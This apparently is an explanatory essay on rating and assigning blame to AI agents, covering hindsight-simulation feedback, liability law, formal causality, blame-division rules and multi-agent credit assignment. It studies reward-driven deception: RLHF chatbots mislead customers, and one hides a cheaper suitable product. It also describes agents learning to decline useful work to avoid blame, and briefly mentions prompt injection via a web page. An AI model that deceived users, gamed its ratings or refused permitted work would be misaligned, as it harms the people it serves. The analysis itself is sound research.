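Here w is the worker's pay, x is the result, and y is anything else the employer can observe. The worker's marginal utility, u′, is the value of a little extra pay, and this value falls as pay rises. The function f gives the probability of observing x and y when effort is a, and f_a is how fast that probability changes as effort increases. The constants λ and μ set the general level of pay and the strength of the incentive. The equation means that pay should be higher after observations that extra effort makes more likely, and lower after those it makes less likely.

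The informativeness principle follows from this. A signal y should affect pay if it adds information about effort that the result x doesn't already provide. Otherwise it should have no effect, because using it would only expose the worker to more luck.

The employer in this model can predict how hard the worker will try under a given contract, so a bad result doesn't show that the worker was lazy. The employer should still pay less after a bad result, since the worker would otherwise have no reason to try. This may be the best argument for penalizing an agent that did nothing wrong. Even if the penalty is undeserved in a particular case, it makes carelessness less rewarding on average.

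The website example shows how much an evaluator can learn from a result. Suppose 10% of releases run into a bad setting left by a colleague, and a careful agent would check for it and get it corrected. The hosting company also fails 5% of the time, whatever the agent does. A release then ends in an outage 5% of the time if the agent checks and 14.5% of the time if it doesn't. An evaluator who sees only the outage therefore has some evidence that the agent skipped the check.

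If the evaluator can also see the hosting company's status page, then by the same principle it should ignore outages that happened while the host was down. The site would have been down whether or not the agent checked, so those outages aren't evidence about the agent and shouldn't affect its rating. Any other outage could only have happened because the agent didn't check, which makes the remaining outages much better evidence.

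But an evaluator should still rate the agent on an outage that somebody else caused if the agent's choice could have changed the result. If the colleague left a bad setting and the host was working, the site would go down only if the agent failed to check. The colleague's mistake therefore makes the outage more informative about the agent. An evaluator who excused the agent whenever a colleague was at fault would throw away the most useful cases.

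A developer can often see every command an AI agent ran, while the employer in Holmström's model can't see the worker's effort at all. An employer who could see effort, and knew how much was best, would do better to reward it directly and ignore luck. Results remain useful for rating agents when nobody has time to read several hundred actions, or when the developer has the full record but doesn't know how often colleagues leave bad settings. They add little when a competent reviewer has checked the agent's decision and knows the risks.

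### Ratings given before the result

A rating that comes too early can reward an agent for sounding helpful. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in chatbots that advise customers. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), shows raters a simulated result before asking for a rating.

The training works as follows:

1. A customer, real or simulated, asks the chatbot for advice and decides what to buy.
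2. A second AI model, called the world model, simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
3. A rater considers both the conversation and the simulated result, and says which of two chatbots gave the better service.
4. An ordinary RLHF method trains the chatbot on these preferences.

The difference from ordinary feedback lies in whose beliefs determine the rating. In simplified notation,

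$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

Here s is the true situation, including what the product can do, and U(s) is how well things will turn out for the customer in that situation. A rating given before the result depends on b, the customer's beliefs after talking to the chatbot, so the chatbot can raise it by making false claims. A rating given after a simulated result depends on P, the world model's beliefs. If the world model isn't given the conversation, the chatbot can't improve the simulated product by lying about it.

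In the main experiments, a customer could buy one of three products or nothing. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. The researchers scored the customer's true utility as −1 for a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. A large language model played the customers and supplied the preferences used in training.

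Ordinary RLHF taught one chatbot to please customers while misleading them. Satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. When training used hindsight from simulated outcomes, satisfaction was only 0.41 but true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model itself served as the world model, so the simulations didn't have to be especially accurate.

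Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, with ten people using each chatbot in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. Buyers could then return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
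| Rating after the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Return rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer relying on them would have missed a large difference in how well the chatbots served people. This is strong evidence against asking customers for ratings before they know the facts. It is weaker evidence against decision ratings in general, because an expert who could see the product list would have caught the false claims without waiting for a purchase. The experiments also had no third parties who could spoil a good recommendation, such as by delivering a broken television.

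Agents can game result ratings too if the rater sees only part of the result. Liang and colleagues report one failure in which a chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 dishwasher and didn't mention that a $770 one also met the customer's requirement. The simulated result showed only that the purchased dishwasher was suitable, so an agent trained this way can benefit from hiding better alternatives.

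When the outcome depends on chance, showing the rater a single simulated result lets luck back into the rating. In the simpler choice between shipping and holding back, with a 10% chance of the colleague's error, shipping is worth +7 on average, but one simulated release in ten ends at −20 and makes holding back look better. If the rater sees the average of ten simulated releases, shipping looks worse only about 1% of the time. The rater needs more runs when the choice is close. At a 30% chance of error, shipping is worth +1 on average, and holding back still looks better about 35% of the time when the rater sees an average of ten runs.

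The averaging has to happen before the rater chooses. At a 40% chance of error, shipping loses 2 on average, but a rater who sees one result at a time and always picks the better one will prefer shipping 60% of the time. Collecting more such choices won't help, as Knox and colleagues showed for preferences based on partial return. Scoring each result numerically or showing raters the average would avoid this problem.

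The theory behind RLHS calls for repeated sampling of possible situations. With enough samples, the average rating approaches the expected value of the agent's choice, and subtracting it from the value of the best alternative gives regret. If the world model's probabilities are correct, the average then rates the agent's decision instead of a single result.

### Responsibility and how often to act

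Even a careful driver sometimes has accidents, and one who drives twice as far will have about twice as many. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell uses this point to compare negligence, a legal rule under which people pay for the harm they cause only if they were careless, with strict liability, under which they pay however careful they were.

Suppose someone does a risky activity n times and gets a total benefit of B(n). Each time, they spend c on precautions, which leaves an expected harm to others of L(c). In simplified form, society wants them to maximize

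$$B(n) - n\,[c + L(c)]$$

Strict liability makes them pay for both c and L(c), so they choose the right level of care and the right amount of activity. Negligence can make them take enough care, but they then pay nothing for the harm that remains, so they do too much of the activity. Courts could in principle correct this by judging how often the person should have driven, but that is much harder than judging whether they drove carefully.

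A reviewer who judges an agent's work one task at a time may miss the same thing. Suppose an agent keeps making small cosmetic releases, each worth 0.2 to the user. It checks each one carefully, but 1% still cause an outage worth −30, so each release loses 0.1 on average. A reviewer who asks only whether the agent was careful will approve them all. If the result is rated instead, the agent will eventually learn to make fewer. A reviewer who rates decisions by regret would also notice the problem, but only if they remembered to ask whether the release was worth making.

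Shavell's argument also shows how result ratings can discourage useful work. Strict liability leads to the right amount of activity only if the person who pays for the harm also receives the benefit. An agent's rating may count an outage in full but a fix hardly at all, because users complain about broken sites more readily than they praise working ones. Shipping the fix worth 10, with a 10% chance of an outage worth −30, is worth 7 to the user on average. If the fix adds only 2 to the agent's rating, shipping scores −1 on average, and the agent will learn not to ship.

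Rating an agent on harm it didn't cause can also give it a reason to turn down useful work. Suppose a site goes down half the time whatever the agent does. Fixing its code is worth 10, but the outages bring the agent's average result down to −5. If declined jobs score 0, the agent does better by turning this one down. Experiments would be needed to show whether trained agents learn to do this. A developer could remove the incentive by scoring declined jobs on what happened to the site afterwards, which would average −15, but would then have to track sites the agent had declined to work on.

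## The case for dividing blame by causal responsibility

An agent rated on results will get low ratings on badly run sites for outages it could not have prevented, and it can avoid those ratings by turning the work down. Dividing the penalty among the causes of each outage removes this incentive to refuse work. If the site would have gone down anyway, the agent's share is zero and it keeps the credit for its fix. But the agent can still bear a share when a colleague made the mistake, because its own action may also have been a cause.

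To divide a penalty, a developer needs a rule for what counts as a cause and how much weight to give each one. Several such rules have precise definitions, and they give different results even for simple outages.

### Outages with too many causes

The simplest rule is the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the but-for test. Under this test, the agent's release is a cause of the outage in variant B but not in variant A, where the site would have gone down without it.

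The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. In variant C, the agent's release contains a bug that crashes the site, and at the same moment a colleague switches off the wrong server. The site would still have gone down without the release, and it would still have gone down without the colleague's mistake, so by this test neither one caused the outage.

Backup causes produce a similar problem. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files a minute before a clean-up script was due to delete them. The customer would have lost the files either way, but it seems wrong to conclude that the agent didn't cause the loss.

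Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solve this by applying the but-for test under altered circumstances. Roughly, an action is an actual cause of an outcome if both happened and the outcome would have depended on the action in some suitable variation of the situation. If the colleague in variant C had left the server alone, the site would have gone down with the release and stayed up without it, so the release counts as a cause. The colleague's mistake also counts as a cause.

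The definition needs limits on which variations count. Chockler and Halpern explain these limits in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) with an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw is a cause of the bottle breaking, but Billy's isn't, because his rock never hit the bottle and, if that fact stays fixed, his throw makes no difference to whether it breaks.

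*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a later version of the definition, which lets us hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. This works well for the deleted files. The clean-up script did not in fact delete them, and if we hold that fixed, the files would have survived if the agent had left them alone. In variant C, this version treats the faulty release and the switched-off server together as the cause, and each as part of it.

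Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) show in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* that a group's actions cause an outcome in this later sense only if the group could have brought about a different one, given how everyone else was behaving. This makes the definition promising for training, since an agent can't learn to prevent harm it never had the power to prevent.

### A number for each cause

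Chockler and Halpern turn this yes-or-no judgment into a degree of responsibility:

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

An action that helped cause an outcome has a responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. An action that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1.

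For the website, the agent's responsibility is 0 in variant A, 1 in variant B and 1/2 in variant C. The colleague's is also 1 in variant B, so the numbers don't have to add up to 1, and a developer who multiplied each by the harm would penalize the same outage twice. The agent bears less responsibility in variant C, where its code would have crashed the site by itself, than in variant B, where its fix was sound. This is because the formula measures how close the outcome came to depending on a single action, not how badly anyone behaved. It seems better suited to another use Chockler and Halpern propose, checking whether a system can survive the failure of any one component.

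The number also depends on how the situation is modelled. If the model includes only who threw a rock, Suzy's responsibility is 1/2. Her responsibility rises to 1 if the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, but falls back to 1/2 if the modeller excludes cases where Billy throws and misses, on the grounds that his aim is perfect. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a more extreme example, in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first voter may split the votes between candidates, the second voter's responsibility for their shared victory is 1/2. If the 1,000 votes must stay together, the second voter's responsibility is 0 because the single vote can never matter. Two engineers could therefore agree on everything that happened in an outage and still calculate different shares of responsibility.

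### What the agent could have expected

Degree of responsibility takes no account of what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the responsibility the agent should have expected to bear, averaged over the situations it thought possible before acting:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_i \Pr(\text{situation } i) \times \text{responsibility in situation } i$$

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. In variant B, an agent that reasonably puts the chance of a bad setting at 10% has a degree of blame of 0.1 for shipping.

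The degree of blame depends on which beliefs are used to calculate it. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous has no blame given their own beliefs, but a lot given the beliefs they would have had after reading the medical literature. If the agent ignored a log showing bad settings before half of all releases, its blame is 0.5 given what it should have known, and 1 given what everyone knows after the outage. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories have used all three standards. Using the last one to rate an agent brings back outcome bias.

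Neither number considers what else the agent could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness does. It starts with how much an action a raised the probability of a bad outcome φ compared with an alternative a′:

$$\delta = \max\big(0,\ \Pr(\varphi \text{ if } a) - \Pr(\varphi \text{ if } a')\big)$$

It then makes an allowance for the cost of the alternative:

$$\text{blameworthiness relative to } a' = \delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\ 0)}{N}$$

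The function c gives the cost of each action. N is larger than any of these costs, and the larger it is, the less cost excuses the agent. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value across the alternative actions. The allowance for cost explains why people don't usually blame someone for not giving up their own life to save another's.

In variant A, shipping doesn't change the chance of an outage, so δ is 0 and the agent's blameworthiness is 0 for any N. In variant B, with a 10% chance of a bad setting, shipping raises the chance of an outage by 0.1 compared with holding back. Holding back has a cost of 10, the value of the lost fix, so if N is 20, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.1 × (20 − 10)/20 = 0.05. If the agent could instead have checked the configuration at a cost of 1 and had any error corrected, its blameworthiness would be nearly twice as high, at 0.1 × (20 − 1)/20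 = 0.095.

Blameworthiness is measured for one outcome at a time. In this example, holding back carries no blame for an outage, so an agent trained only to avoid blame for outages would never ship. The developer also has to count the blame for leaving the bug in place. One way is to multiply each outcome's δ by its harm and drop the allowance for cost, which would otherwise count the lost fix twice. Shipping then scores 0.1 × 30 = 3 points of blame and holding back scores 1 × 10 = 10. The difference of 7 equals the average value of shipping. At a 50% chance of error, shipping scores 15 and holding back still scores 10, so holding back is better.

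None of these numbers depends on whether the site went down. Blameworthiness is therefore close to a decision rating and has the same weakness, since somebody has to estimate the probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't think the agent's own estimates should always be used. A drunk driver may believe that an accident is unlikely, but that shouldn't reduce the blame.

### When somebody acts afterwards

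The law can also excuse people for harm they helped cause if a later act by someone else breaks the chain of causation. According to H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, this normally happens when the later act was free, deliberate and informed. An ordinary slip usually doesn't break the chain. Courts are also less likely to treat the chain as broken if the first person could have foreseen the later act, especially if that person had a duty to guard against it.

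In Variant B, the colleague entered the bad setting before the agent shipped, so there was no intervening act. There would be one if an employee waited for a release, when the team had muted its alerts, and then deliberately wiped the servers. The release would pass the but-for test if the employee would not have acted without that cover. A court would probably still treat the sabotage as the cause. Rating the agent down would teach it little except that harm sometimes follows a release.

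Suppose the agent leaves a default password in place and an attacker uses it. This attack is just as deliberate, but it is a familiar danger that passwords exist to prevent. An agent that follows instructions an attacker has planted on a web page has also fallen for a familiar danger. If the developer excused every harm involving a deliberate attack, the agent would have no incentive to resist attacks. Foreseeability matters because an agent can learn to guard against dangers that recur, whether or not someone else is at fault.

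The legal rule is mostly all-or-nothing, while the blameworthiness formula assigns blame by degrees. Under the formula, an intervention that nobody could have expected adds almost nothing to the probability of harm, so the agent gets almost no blame for it. Raters may follow neither approach. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* found that when a human and an AI both intended harm, people saw the human as more of a cause, even if the human was further from the outcome.

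### Dividing a group's blame

Judging each party separately can leave most of the blame for a harm unassigned. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of fishermen who together wipe out the local fish. Each can reasonably say that the others would have overfished anyway, so each is only slightly blameworthy, even though the group could easily have saved the fish. The same could happen if ten AI agents overloaded a shared database and no single agent could have prevented the crash by stopping.

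Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, solve this by first working out the blameworthiness of the group and then dividing it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. To calculate a Shapley value, imagine the parties joining the group one at a time. Record how much each adds to the total on joining, and average this over every possible order. (Some learning algorithms use the same calculation to assign credit during training.)

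For an outage worth −30, the calculation is short. In variant B, the outage needs both the agent and the colleague, so whoever joins second adds all 30 points of harm, and each gets 15 on average. In variant C, whoever joins first adds all 30, and each again gets 15. In variant A, the colleague adds 30 in either order and the agent adds nothing. The agent's results under the three rules are:

| | But-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share of the harm |
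|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A: the site would have gone down anyway | No | 0 | 0 |
| Variant B: the outage needed both | Yes | 1 | 15 |
| Variant C: either was enough | No | 1/2 | 15 |

Unlike the degrees of responsibility, the Shapley shares always add up to the total harm. But the agent gets the same share for a sound fix in variant B as for a faulty one in variant C.

### Fair shares and good incentives

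Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, take account of how well each party could have acted. They divide up the gap between the expected return that a group achieved and the best it could have achieved. For every subset of the group, they calculate how much the return would have improved if that subset had acted as well as possible while everyone else carried on as before. They then compare five ways to turn these improvements into blame:

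- Marginal contribution charges each party for the improvement it could have made alone.
- The Shapley value averages each party's added improvement over all orders of joining.
- The Banzhaf index is similar but gives every subset equal weight. With two parties it matches the Shapley value.
- Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without charging any subset more than the improvement it could have made.
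- Average participation, their own proposal, splits each subset's possible improvement equally among the members who could matter, then averages over the subsets.

The website shows how much the choice matters. In variant B with a 50% chance of error, shipping has an expected return of −5. The best possible return is 10, if the agent ships and the colleague makes no errors, so the group loses 15. If the agent holds back, the return is 0 and the group loses 10. The agent should therefore hold back, but the rules don't all reward it for doing so:

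| Rule | Agent's blame for shipping | Agent's blame for holding back | Total blame when the agent ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Average participation | 4.2 | 1.7 | 11.7 |

Under the Shapley value, the agent gets twice as much blame for holding back, the better decision, as for shipping. When it ships, most of the blame goes to the colleague, whose errors cause the loss. When it holds back, recovering the lost 10 would require both the colleague to stop making errors and the agent to ship, so they split the blame equally. An agent trained only to reduce its Shapley blame would ship whenever the chance of error was below two in three, although shipping is worthwhile only below one in three.

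This is an example of a general problem. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can have all four of these properties:

1. The shares add up to the total loss.
2. Parties that contribute equally get equal blame.
3. A party that makes no difference to any subset gets no blame.
4. A party never gets more blame for acting in a way that leads to a better result, if everyone else acts as before.

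The proof uses a game in which two players each choose 0, 1 or 2. If both choose 0, they earn nothing. If both choose 2, or one chooses 0 and the other 2, they earn 2 together. Every other combination earns 0.9. When both choose 0, they earn 2 less than the best possible result, and the first two properties require each player to take 1 of the blame. If one player switches to 1, they earn 0.9 whatever the other player does, so only the player who switched could improve the result. That player must take the blame for the whole remaining loss, so their blame rises from 1 to 1.1 even though the switch improved the result.

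A developer therefore has to compromise on at least one property. The Shapley value lacks the fourth, so it can reward worse behaviour. Marginal contribution lacks the first, and in the table it assigns 20 points of blame for a loss of 15. Average participation satisfies only weaker versions of both.

The same trade-offs appeared in simulations. In one, a program steered a character across a grid while a second program could override its moves for a small penalty. The researchers varied how accurately the second program modelled the first. Marginal contribution and average participation gave the second program the least blame when its model was correct, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

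Another simulation tested coordination among four programs that all made the wrong move. When any one of them could have fixed the result, marginal contribution assigned more total blame than the loss. When fixing it took two programs, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame to anyone, even though the programs could have avoided the loss together. The Shapley value always assigned blame equal to the full loss.

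Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested what happens when nobody knows exactly how each party behaves. Calculating Shapley values from a best guess typically gave some party too much blame, and the errors grew with the uncertainty. A more cautious method never blamed anyone too much, but it assigned less and less blame overall, which could let bad behaviour go unpunished. The researchers conclude that there is "no single best choice" of rule.

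### When parties react to what they see

The 2021 rules apply to average performance, but a user usually complains about one outage. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies the causes of single outcomes when each party sees only part of the situation.

Halpern and Pearl's later definition can assign blame to someone who had no control over the result. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water, and an assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. The definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death because, if the poison stays in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the victim would have died either way. An AI agent could face the same problem if it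 had time to secure only one of two servers and an attacker watched which one it chose, then attacked the other.

The paper's own definition separates actions that someone took with the same information from actions that would have followed from different information, and under it only the assassin is to blame. The paper also fixes a loophole in the degree of responsibility. An assassin who poisons the water once has a responsibility of 1, but one who would have tried again if the first attempt hadn't happened has only 1/2, because two things would have to change to save the victim. Under the new methods, both get 1. This matters for training because an agent shouldn't be able to reduce its penalty by being ready to repeat its mistake.

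The researchers compared the definitions on 250 simulated card games that a team of two had failed to win. In one simple game, they found 19 minimal sets of changes that would have turned a draw into a win. Depending on how they weighted these sets, either player could get more of the responsibility. They also corrected the older definitions for the problems they had identified. The largest resulting change in any game, totaled across the players' responsibility scores, ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the method. Changes this large aren't typical, but they are large enough to put a penalty on the wrong player.

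The calculations also relied on information that a developer would rarely have. The researchers assumed they knew every player's policy and every random event, and their program searched every alternative action. Automated tools for finding the cause of a failed task have to work without this knowledge. When chance plays a part, several models can fit everything that happened but predict different outcomes for actions that weren't taken.

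### Training an agent on its own share

Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, trained an agent with a penalty only for harm it had caused. The agent could camp safely for a reward of 10 or unsafely for a reward of 20, but unsafe camping burned down the forest, for a loss of 100. A pyromaniac would eventually burn the forest down anyway.

An ordinary learning agent camped unsafely, because the forest was going to burn anyway and camping unsafely scored −80 rather than −90. The agent trained on its own blame camped safely. It had learned that it could affect its own campfire but not the pyromaniac. Its estimated blame was 0.99 for an unsafe campfire and close to 0 for the pyromaniac's fire.

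This is an advantage over rating results. An agent that releases faulty code during an outage someone else caused does no extra harm, so rating results wouldn't discourage it. If the agent can't tell when an outage is coming, it may be just as careless with working sites. But the experiment doesn't show that the blame-trained agent made a better choice in this forest, which burned either way. The agent scored 10 lower under the original rewards. Herlau also gave it a diagram of what could cause a fire, which is much harder to draw for a company's software.

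### Whether the choice of rule is a moral choice

Critics can object that using a formula only hides a moral judgment behind a number. An example in Triantafyllou and colleagues' 2021 paper supports this objection. One driver has run a stop sign and can no longer avoid a crash. The other is driving below the speed limit and would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. A rule based only on consequences puts more blame on the second driver, while a rule based on duties blames the first, and better data about the crash won't settle which rule is right.

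The objection is correct, but it also applies to the alternatives. A result rating penalizes the agent for the whole outage, and a decision rating ignores any harm that followed from a good decision, so each also involves a choice about who should bear the consequences of bad luck. An explicit formula at least makes that choice visible. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes giving each party a score between 0 and 1 for each kind of responsibility and recording the weight given to each kind. Users or regulators could then challenge the weights.

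A developer training an agent also has a narrower choice to make than a court, because the developer only needs to decide which penalty will make the agent act better, not what it deserves. If the agent is the only party in training, its share and the colleague's don't have to add up to the harm, so the developer can give up the first of the four properties and keep the fourth. Marginal contribution does this. It is the best rule for dividing blame when one agent is in training, and it is a decision rating: in the website example, it gives exactly the same numbers as regret, 0 for shipping at a 10% chance of error and 5 at a 50% chance.

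Dividing blame is more useful when a developer is training several agents that work together. If two of them must both change before anything improves, marginal contribution can give both a score of 0, so neither has a reason to change. The Shapley value and average participation would penalize both, but the Shapley value can sometimes penalize an agent for making the better decision.

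## Learning methods that separate an agent's contribution from other causes

Researchers who train teams of programs faced this problem long before anyone rated a coding agent. A team that plays a game or routes data through a network usually gets one score, and each member has to learn from it. Several methods therefore divide the credit within the learning algorithm. They compare the result of a run with an estimate of what would have happened if one agent had acted differently, or of what usually happens. They differ mainly in how they make that estimate and how much they need to know about the other agents.

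In the example below, we assume that the colleague makes the configuration error 20% of the time and that the agent, early in its training, ships half the time. Shipping is then worth 4 on average in both variants. Holding back is worth 0 in variant B and −6 in variant A, where the outage can happen even if the agent holds back.

### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed difference rewards around 2000. An agent's difference reward is the team's result minus the result the team would have had if that agent had taken some default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write it as

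$$D^a = r(s, \mathbf{u}) - r\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, c^a)\big)$$

Here r is the team's reward, s is the situation, and **u** is the list of all the agents' actions. In the second term, agent a takes the default action cᵃ and the other agents' actions stay the same. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls an early version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees his town as it would be if he had never been born.

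This example uses holding back as the default. In variant A, an agent that ships during an outage gets −20 − (−30) = +10. It also gets +10 if there is no outage, so the colleague's mistake doesn't affect its score. In variant B, an agent that ships into a bad setting gets −20 − 0 = −20, the same as its result rating, because the site would have stayed up if the agent had held back.

The second term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so any action that raises the agent's difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount. Giving every agent the team's full reward has this property too, but it makes learning harder. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) considers routers in a large network. Giving each router the full reward would require sending it the entire network's throughput at every step, and one router's choices would barely affect that total.

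Difference rewards require a simulator or a known reward function, since nobody observes what would have happened under the default. They also require choosing a default, which can be hard. Suppose the default is checking the configuration and then shipping, which is worth 9 if the host stays up. The agent's score for shipping during an outage falls from +10 to +1 in variant A and from −20 to −29 in variant B. Its score for holding back also falls by 9 in each variant, so the two actions keep their order and the agent learns the same thing. But anyone who read the score as a measure of blame would reach a different verdict for each default.

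### COMA

Foerster and colleagues avoid choosing a default by comparing the agent's action with its own usual behaviour. Their method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), scores an action as

$$A^a(s, \mathbf{u}) = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u')\big)$$

Q is the total reward that a trained model, called a critic, predicts for the team. The sum averages this prediction over all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by the probability πᵃ that it would take each one given its observations so far, τᵃ. The other agents' actions stay fixed. Wolpert and Tumer had already used the same comparison, which they called the aristocrat utility. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes it as the difference between an agent's actual action and its average one.

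In variant A, during an outage, the agent's usual behaviour would average −25, so shipping scores −20 − (−25) = +5. In variant B, with the bad setting in place, its usual behaviour would average −10, so shipping scores −20 − (−10) = −10. If the setting is fine, shipping scores +5. These scores move closer to zero as the agent ships more often. If it ships nine times in ten, they are +1 in variant A and −2 in variant B with the bad setting.

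Shipping was the right decision given a 20% chance of error, but COMA scores it −10 here because the critic has information the agent lacked. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the other agents' actions and everything any agent observed among the critic's inputs. This works for a team in a simulator, where the developer controls every agent and can inspect the game, but in a company the critic would need access to what the colleague typed. Despite the occasional −10, the scores for shipping average +2 over many releases, so the agent should eventually learn to ship.

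Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in StarCraft, a strategy video game. A separate agent controlled each unit and could see only part of the battlefield. On average, COMA did significantly better than the other methods of its type they tried, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that could see the whole state of the game.

### Skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, remove chance events by averaging over them. They treat the environment as an imaginary second agent, "nature", which moves after each of the real agent's actions and picks what happens next. The total reward of a run, G, then splits exactly into three parts:

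$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t \big[A(s_t, a_t) + \gamma B(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big]$$

$$B(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s_t, a_t\big]$$

V(s₀) is what the agent can expect from the starting situation if it behaves as usual. A, the skill term, measures how much better an action is, on average, than the agent's usual choice. B, the luck term, measures how much better or worse the next situation turned out than expected after that action. The discount factor γ can be 1 in a short task like this one.

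In variant B, the agent's usual behaviour is worth 2 and shipping is worth 4, so shipping has a skill term of +2. An outage brings the total to −20:

$$-20 = 2 + 2 - 24$$

Luck therefore accounts for −24 of the total when the outage occurs. If the colleague makes no error, the total is +10 and luck accounts for +6. Luck averages zero over many releases, since 0.2 × (−24) + 0.8 × 6 = 0. An algorithm that learned only from the skill term would reward shipping by the same amount whether or not the site went down.

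However, only the unexpected part of an outcome counts as luck, so the agent is still penalized for the colleague's predictable errors. The penalty grows as the colleague gets more careless. If the colleague makes the error half the time, shipping is worth −5 and an outage contains only −15 of luck. Shipping then has a skill term of −2.5, even on days when nothing breaks. If the colleague always makes the error, an outage contains no luck and the skill term for shipping is −10.

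This would be perverse as a judgment of fault, but it gives the agent a reason to wait when its colleague is careless. The method also penalizes the agent only for harm that its choice could change. In variant A, frequent outages lower the value of the starting situation, but the skill term for shipping stays at +5 however often the colleague errs.

"Nature" here includes the colleague, the payment service, the user and any attacker, and the method doesn't identify which of them caused the bad luck. It also assumes that nature's patterns of behavior are fixed. If an attacker studies the agent and changes tactics, estimates of luck based on earlier attacks could be badly wrong.

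Pan and Schölkopf learn the three parts from data by fitting them to add up to the observed rewards. They also require luck to average zero after each action, which means knowing the probability of every possible next situation. These probabilities are usually unknown, so Pan and Schölkopf trained a second network to model what the environment might do. They tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. In games without chance, including the luck term made no difference, as expected. In games with chance, the version with both terms learned best, followed by the one with only the skill term and then the one with neither. The second network requires more computation and adds settings to tune, which they list as the method's main limitation.

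### Counterfactual Shapley credit

An agent may take several hundred actions before an outage, and most may not have contributed to it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the result of a single run among the agent's own actions. The method treats the colleague as part of the environment.

The method replays a run in a simulator with some of the actions replaced. For a set Z of replaced actions, it calculates

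$$f(Z) = Y - Y_Z$$

where Y is the total reward the agent actually got and Y_Z is the total in the replay. The credit for action t is then

$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\big]$$

T is the number of actions in the run, and the sum covers every set that leaves out action t. An action that makes no difference in any replay gets no credit. The credits add up to the actual result minus the result with every action replaced. A run of 100 actions has too many sets to try them all, so the method samples a few. One replay can update the credit of all 100 actions. Li and colleagues prove that training on these credits instead of the original rewards leaves the best policy unchanged.

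The SkillLuck test has 100 steps. The first action takes the agent down one of two paths. On the skill path, the last action decides whether the agent gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck path, a coin toss decides the reward, whatever the agent does. The agent should therefore take the skill path, but it has to work out that its first action mattered and that most of the others didn't. Some versions of the test also add random noise to every reward.

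The experiments compared the new method with eight other credit assignment methods and two standard algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, which is widely used in RLHF. Each condition had 50 runs. Without noise, several of the others did as well or better. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, much larger than the reward at stake, the new method beat all of them, and both standard algorithms failed. In another 100-step task, where only the first action mattered and the noise was larger still, it found the best behaviour in every run, compared with about 58% of runs for REINFORCE and about 5% for PPO.

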